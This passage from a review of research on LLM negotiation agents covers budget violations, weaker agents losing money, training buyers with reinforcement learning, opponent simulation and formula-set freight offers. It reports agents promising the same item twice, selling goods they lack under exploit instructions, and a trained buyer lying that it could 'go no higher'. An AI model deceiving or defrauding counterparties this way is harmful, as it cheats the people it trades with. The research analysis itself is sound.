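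A model can thus resist a seller's lies and still accept the first proposal without comparing it with others, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Training against manipulation may have no effect on that habit. The manipulation test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the deceptive text was part of a fixed description. A seller that adjusted its story to each customer's questions might have been more persuasive.

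### Budgets and unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025; not the PieArena team) studied haggling over cars, electronics and property. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

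Each buyer had one of five budgets. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596, the budgets ranged from $17,277 (a fifth below wholesale) to $32,394 (a fifth above retail). No deal could satisfy both sides at the lowest budget. The table shows how often each model broke its own limit across all five budgets.

| Model | Bought above its budget | Sold below its cost |
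|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the risk to people with little money. Buyers broke their limits only at the three budgets below the retail price, where the violation rate was about 5% for o4-mini and nearly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some violations may be recording errors, since GPT-4o decided from the conversation whether the buyer had accepted and at what price. Most recent models in TERMS-Bench broke their limits far less often.

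Buyers whose budgets exceeded the retail price could overpay without breaking any limit. Some of the weaker models did so after they revealed their budget at the seller's request and the seller used that figure as its price. Similarly, exact values made traders more demanding in the auctions that Erdogan and colleagues ran. Zhu and colleagues say they told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but the full buyer prompt in their appendix contains no such line, so the buyers may not have disobeyed any instruction.

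Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Zhu and colleagues think a generous budget makes buyers settle too early. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with a budget below retail can't accept until the price has fallen to that budget. But at low budgets, weak buyers often kept asking for discounts until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its lowest price.

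Zhu and colleagues' clearest result is that the side with the weaker agent gets a worse price. When DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. The discount fell to 3.0% with GPT-3.5 as the buyer and rose to 17.4% with GPT-3.5 as the seller. They report that buyers with weak agents paid about 1% to 2% more and sellers with weak agents earned 7% to 14% less.

The figures for sellers greatly understate the damage because they measure price, not profit. At a discount of 6.1%, the Camry sells for about $25,350 and leaves the seller a profit of $3,750. At 17.4%, it sells for about $22,300 and leaves roughly $700, so a 12% drop in price cuts the profit by about four-fifths. The study's dollar averages also depend heavily on property, since the average payment was over $1.4 million, so the percentage discounts are a better guide to a typical sale.

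The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, but a GPT-3.5 buyer's discount varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller. In Project Deal, a stronger model was worth about the same in either role. The two studies may differ because of their rules or because of their models, since GPT-3.5 was far weaker than Haiku 4.5. In both studies, the owner of the weaker agent lost money whether buying or selling.

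### Promising the same phone twice

Newer models rarely break a budget, but they make other mistakes when a market continues from one deal to the next. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each, using goods from eBay listings. Three markets ran for 30 simulated days, each with a single model controlling all its agents. The researchers then copied each market, put one of five test models in control of 20 agents, and ran the copy for another week. They did this with ordinary instructions, with deadlines and sales targets, and with instructions to exploit other traders.

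Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so a seller had to keep track of what it had already promised. With ordinary instructions, all five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. A seller could agree to sell the same phone to one buyer for $200 and to another for $210, and each negotiation could look sensible by itself. Sales targets and deadlines made every model do this more often.

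When the test sellers had ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals they agreed to went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When they were instructed to exploit others, the figure rose to 33.4% on average and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The increase reflects both sellers following harmful instructions and buyers failing to protect themselves. Buyers could inspect goods when they met the seller but not when the goods came by post, so even a careful buyer could not have prevented every loss.

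The test agents' average weekly earnings also rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling things they never had. Agents could rate and report one another, but a week may have been too short for dishonest sellers to lose much business because of a bad reputation.

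## Training against one opponent and adapting over repeated rounds

In Anthropic's markets, using a stronger model helped owners more than changing the instructions did. A developer can also train a model to bargain. Training takes thousands of practice negotiations, usually against a single counterpart, so the model may learn to beat that counterpart and little else. Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights unchanged and have the model adjust to each counterpart as they negotiate.

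### Imitation, then practice

Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, in the haggling game from their tournament. The models first learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce the moves DeepSeek-R1 made when bargaining with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Each model played each scenario eight times and became more likely to repeat whatever had scored above the average of the eight.

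After each stage, the researchers tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which they had not used in training. The table covers scenarios in which a deal was possible.

| Measure | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share per deal | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's share per deal | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
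| 14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

After imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, practice taught them to close deals again. Holding out did not always increase their overall gain. Before training, the 14B seller took an average of 39.4% of the available gain in deals it closed with GPT-4.1, or 38% across all talks, counting failures as zero. After imitation, sellers' shares were at most 68% in every price bracket, but the 14B seller lost half its deals, so its average across all talks was at most 34%. Imitation did help the weaker 8B buyer, which closed more deals on better terms and raised its share of the available gain from 12% to 28%.

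Bergemann and colleagues trace the conflict to the reward in the second stage:

reward = 0.5 × readable output + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistent offers + surplus share

The last term is zero both when talks fail and when the model accepts a loss. Suppose a seller's cost is 100 and the buyer will pay at most 90. The seller should walk away, since selling at 90 loses 10, but both choices earn the same reward. Only a deal can earn a reward from this term, so the model learns to close deals. Results from impossible deals like this one fit this explanation. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller sold at a loss in 4% of them before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after practice. The 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

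The explanation is less convincing where a deal was possible, because there the last term rewards exactly what a negotiator should maximise. The 14B seller improved on that term, from at most 34% to about 40%, by closing more deals. The 8B buyer got worse. Even if it had closed every deal after practice, it would have earned 20.4%, less than the 28% it earned after imitation. The other three terms supply up to 1.5 of the 2.5 possible points and may have outweighed the last one, or the training may have been unstable.

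The gains from imitation carried over to both test opponents, which were new at that stage because the transcripts came from DeepSeek-R1 alone. Imitation also helped most where bargaining was hardest. Among buyers with the lowest limits, who have little room to bargain, the 8B model's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. The practice stage produced hardly any gain, so it provides little evidence about transfer.

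### A reward that punishes overspending

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, skipped imitation and used a reward that separates a sensible exit from a bad deal:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model practised as the buyer against an unchanged copy of itself, bargaining over 802 Amazon products with up to six rounds per negotiation. The buyer scored 0 for walking away and −1 for offering more than its budget. Software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from such sales.

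The buyer first learned to open lower, and its deals improved. It then began opening so low that, for a while, many talks ended in deadlock. It raised its opening offers slightly, recovered, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of possible deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to the buyer's growing skill in persuasion.

Their example supports a simpler explanation. The trained buyer seems to have gained mostly by making a low first offer, although only a run without messages could confirm this. The product is a cologne that costs the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget is $56. The untrained buyer offered $50 and then $56, which earned it nothing. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer then offered $25, followed by $30, and got the cologne for a reward of 0.79. To persuade the seller, it said that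 it was short of money and could "go no higher" than $30. The second claim was false, which is consistent with the loss of honesty that Miceli-Barone and colleagues found after training for profit.

The table shows the average reward on 128 products not used in training and, in brackets, the share of talks that ended in a deal.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
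| Same as in training | 0.77 (92%) | 0.01 (73%) | 0.40 (92%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 (75%) | −0.27 (61%) | 0.18 (91%) |
| Begging | 0.70 (77%) | −0.02 (59%) | 0.38 (89%) |
| Insulting | 0.50 (73%) | −0.16 (35%) | 0.23 (64%) |
| Unyielding | 0.12 (40%) | −0.37 (1%) | 0.03 (7%) |

GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort in both roles. Its results as a buyer against the insulting and unyielding sellers come from the paper's appendix and are higher than those in the main text.

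The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half when GPT-5.4 replaced the practice seller. GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell by just over half with the same change, so the drop may mostly reflect a tougher seller. But narrow training also seems to have hurt the trained buyer, because its deal rate fell from 92% to 75% while GPT-5.4's barely changed. The trained buyer probably lost deals by negotiating in a style that the practice seller accepted but the new one did not.

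The trained buyer is ahead of GPT-5.4, but the size of its lead is uncertain. For talks with the GPT-5.4 seller, the paper reports 0.41 as both the trained buyer's reward and its share per deal, which can't both be right because a quarter of the talks failed. If 0.41 is the share per deal, the reward is about 0.31, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5.4 after the same correction.

The three hostile sellers are a weaker test of transfer because each was the model the buyer had practiced against, with an extra paragraph in its prompt. The buyer had already bargained with that model about 30,000 times. The buyer may have reached so many deals with the unyielding seller because it had learned what makes that model concede.

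GPT-5.4 also received no tactical advice beyond an instruction to get the lowest price it could. Written advice helped GPT-5 in TERMS-Bench, and a simple price script beat ChatGPT on similar Amazon products. Comparing the trained model with a well-advised GPT-5.4, or with a script that opens very low, would better show what the training added.

### Nine markets, with training in one

Oh and colleagues varied the market as well as the opponent. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine settings. One is an ordinary sale of a single product. The other eight pair each of four conditions with either one product or several: permitted deception, a monopoly seller, payment by instalments, and a seller with a bad reputation. A monopoly lowered the buyer's score by 0.10 to 0.13 for five older models without training.

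The score, called MERIT, adds three measures that each run up to 1:

score = 1.01 × buyer's surplus share + 0.88 × discount won + 1.10 × match with the desired product

The discount is the drop from the seller's first price, divided by the difference between that price and the seller's cost. Oh and colleagues chose the weights to fit the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

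They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on transcripts that people had preferred. All the transcripts came from the deceptive setting with several products and featured OpenAI and Google models. They tested the model in all nine settings against DeepSeek-V3.2, a seller absent from the training data. Deal rates are in brackets.

| Buyer | One product | Several products |
|---|---|---|
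| Ordinary prompt | 1.325 (89.3%) | 0.986 (65.3%) |
| Prompt that explains the score | 1.413 (91.3%) | 1.410 (86.6%) |
| Fine-tuned | 1.332 (89.6%) | 1.459 (93.1%) |

Against a new opponent, fine-tuning made almost no difference with one product. It improved the average result with several products, but the training data also had several products, and the average includes the training setting itself. Oh and colleagues also built every setting except the ordinary sale on top of the deceptive one, so the monopoly setting tested monopoly and deception together.

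The fine-tuned buyer mainly learned to close deals. If failed talks count as zero, as the published figures imply, its score per completed deal rose only from 1.51 to 1.57 when several products were involved. Explaining the score in the prompt produced much of the same improvement without training. With that prompt, models began to estimate the seller's cost and work out what each price would be worth to them.

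### Rehearsing against an imagined opponent

A trained model brings one strategy to every negotiation, and even the models in TERMS-Bench, which had no such training, kept a stable style across opponents. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that trained the buyer, prove that no fixed strategy is best against every opponent. Their proof uses an odd opponent that accepts a good offer only if it comes with the one message the fixed strategy is least likely to send. In a more realistic test, they tried seven styles, including desperate, rational and fair, and none did best against all the others.

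Access to past negotiations did not seem to be enough for a model to adapt. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained for 20 episodes and were told to reflect on earlier results, but their earnings in the last five episodes were mostly similar to those in the first five. However, one side's gain was the other's loss, so two agents that improved equally would also have shown no change, which weakens this evidence.

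The researchers' remedy adapts an old idea from game theory, fictitious play, in which a player assumes that the opponent will go on behaving as it has on average and chooses the best reply. At each of its turns, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It reviews the earlier negotiations, thinks of five different strategies, and writes a possible message and offer for each.
2. A second model reads the same record, summarises how the opponent behaves, and plays the opponent's part. When unsure, it assumes a reply that favours the agent, which encourages the agent to try things.
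3. For each of the five candidates, the agent and the imagined opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the candidate that led to the best result.

Suppose a buyer with a budget of 63 is considering bids of 46, 50 and 54. In the simulations, bidding 46 ends without a deal, bidding 50 leads to a price of 51, and bidding 54 leads to a price of 55. The buyer's gains would be 0, 12 and 8, so it bids 50. It repeats the process after the real seller answers, and the finished negotiation becomes part of the record for the next one.

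The table shows the gain over ordinary play against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also kept a record of earlier episodes. In the single-reply version, the model imagined all the conversations in one answer instead of having a second model play the opponent.

| Model | Buyer, simulation | Buyer, one reply | Seller, simulation | Seller, one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.0 | +0.0 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
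| Qwen3 | +10.0 | +2.6 | +18.5 | +11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +14.7 | +5.3 |

These are probably percentage points of the available surplus, because the surplus was only 20 and Qwen3's gain as a seller would be nearly all of it if measured in raw units. Claude's gains are small relative to their margins of error. In a resource-exchange game, Claude gained 30.7 from simulation when it moved first, but 27.5 from ordinary extended reasoning, so simulation added little beyond that.

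Two checks suggest that the agent learned about its opponent. As the record grew, the simulations more often picked the candidate that would have worked best against the real opponent. The method still worked when the other side's limit changed every episode, so the agent wasn't just remembering a price.

The method depends on how accurately it imitates the opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that errors add up at most linearly, so if the imagined opponent's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points at each of five replies, the estimated value of a candidate can be wrong by up to a quarter of the maximum reward. The method helps least against a counterpart the agent has never met, because there is no record to imitate. It also uses many more tokens than ordinary play. For Gemini, most of the gain came with four candidates per turn, which used about 11 times as many.

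### Notes from earlier trade talks

An agent can also carry its own notes from one episode to the next. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six fictional countries negotiate tariffs and import shares once a year for five simulated years. An exporter with more orders than capacity fills only part of each order, so a signed deal may deliver less than agreed. The score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and whether countries met their trade targets.

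The TACTIC agent runs on GPT-4o-mini and records which deals worked, how reliable each counterpart was and what to try next. Over 20 episodes against the same opponent, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that carried nothing over between episodes also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2, so something other than earlier lessons must have raised its score, such as easier later episodes. The 8-point gap between the final scores is better evidence of adaptation, but it comes from only three runs against one opponent.

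Sudden changes also lowered TACTIC's score less than that of a model that had only a prompt. When an energy crisis halved one exporter's capacity, TACTIC's score fell by 25% and the prompt-only model's by 42%. When new controls closed off a high-technology export route, the scores fell by 17% and 32%, respectively.

TACTIC's results were less consistent across different opponents. It had the highest score against an agent that acted at random and against two other language-model agents. It scored 63.1 against a program with fixed rules, while a simpler agent that remembered only the current episode scored 65.4. Each pairing had just five episodes, so this difference may be due to chance. Kong and colleagues designed both the agent and the test, and acknowledge that TACTIC's advantage may not carry over to simpler bargaining with immediate results.

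### Random and classic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested adaptation within a single match. Most of their tournaments had 24 players, with two copies of each of ten programmed strategies and two language models. After every phase, successful strategies gained copies and poor ones lost them. The models had access to the moves so far in the current match but not to earlier matches.

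Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1 each. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. One programmed strategy cooperated or betrayed at random. Against it, a model that always betrays averages 3 points a move, while one that always cooperates averages 1.5. Against tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, cooperation usually earns more as long as the match is likely to continue.

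The language models nearly always survived, even when the researchers added a new random player in every phase. Gemini exploited cooperators and adapted its play as conditions changed. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative, which hurt them badly among hostile players. In one tournament, Gemini and one other strategy eliminated all the others.

These results are modest evidence of adaptation. Each tournament ran once, with models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matches averaged about nine moves when each move had a 10% chance of being the last, but little more than one when the chance was 75%, so the models had almost nothing to adapt to in the shorter matches.

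The models' written reasons could also be poor. Gemini once faced a forgiving version of tit for tat that had betrayed it twice and cooperated once. Gemini adapted to these recent moves but misread the rule behind them. It wrote that the opponent would probably betray again and that betrayal would earn it the most points. Returning to cooperation would have earned it about three or four points more, on average, than continuing to betray.

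### Taking the price away from the model

A company can avoid many of these problems by not letting the model set prices. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, describe such a system for a freight broker, who pays carriers to move goods and wants to pay as little as possible. A formula sets every offer, and the language model only puts it into words:

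offer = minimum + (round / 10)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

The broker concedes faster when the gap between the target and the minimum is small, because β here is 3 divided by that gap, expressed as a percentage of the minimum. With a minimum of $1,800 and a target of $1,836, the gap is 2% and β is 1.5. By the fifth of ten rounds, the broker has conceded 63% of the gap and offers about $1,823. With a target of $1,980, the gap is 10% and β is 0.3, so the broker has conceded only 10% of the gap by then.

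The target can change during a negotiation, for example when fuel prices jump. Suppose the target is $1,836 and the broker has offered $1,812 in round two when the target rises to $1,980. The new curve gives $1,803 for round three, so following it would mean lowering the offer, which carriers regard as bad faith. The system instead finds the first whole step on the new curve that is no lower than the last offer, and continues from there. Here that is step five, which makes the next offer about $1,818. If the last offer is already above a new, lower target, the broker keeps its last offer.

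Nguyen and colleagues ran 115,125 simulated negotiations, and the system never took back an offer. It reached about as many agreements and saved about as much money as a 20-billion-parameter model that set its own prices. That model is a weak baseline compared with current frontier models, but the formula takes almost no compute to run.

The separation protects the broker's money from the model's weaknesses. The next offer will be the same even if a carrier begs, lies about its costs or plants instructions in a message. Bad arithmetic by the model cannot push an offer above the broker's ceiling, and an auditor can reproduce every price. The model could still promise something untrue in its message, so the company would have to ensure that only the formula's offers were binding.

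This protection also prevents the broker from responding to what it learns about the carrier. One scripted carrier in the tests walks away if the broker's offer hasn't moved 60% of the way up its full price range by round eight. The formula stops at the target, which the researchers set halfway up the range, so the broker will normally lose this carrier unless an update raises the target, even when it could afford to pay more. A formula that sets only the price also gives the broker no way to find out that a carrier would accept less money for a later pickup.

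Rigid pricing did badly in AgoraBench for a similar reason. Oh and colleagues tested the script of steadily rising offers that had beaten ChatGPT. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was selling one product, buyers using the script reached a deal in 36% of negotiations on average, compared with 96% when the same models set their own prices. The deals they closed were excellent, but the seller often left before the offers rose to a price it would accept.

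A fixed rule is also easy for a counterpart to learn. The freight formula ignores the carrier's behaviour, so a carrier that deals with the broker every week could notice that offers always rise towards the end and wait for the higher offers.
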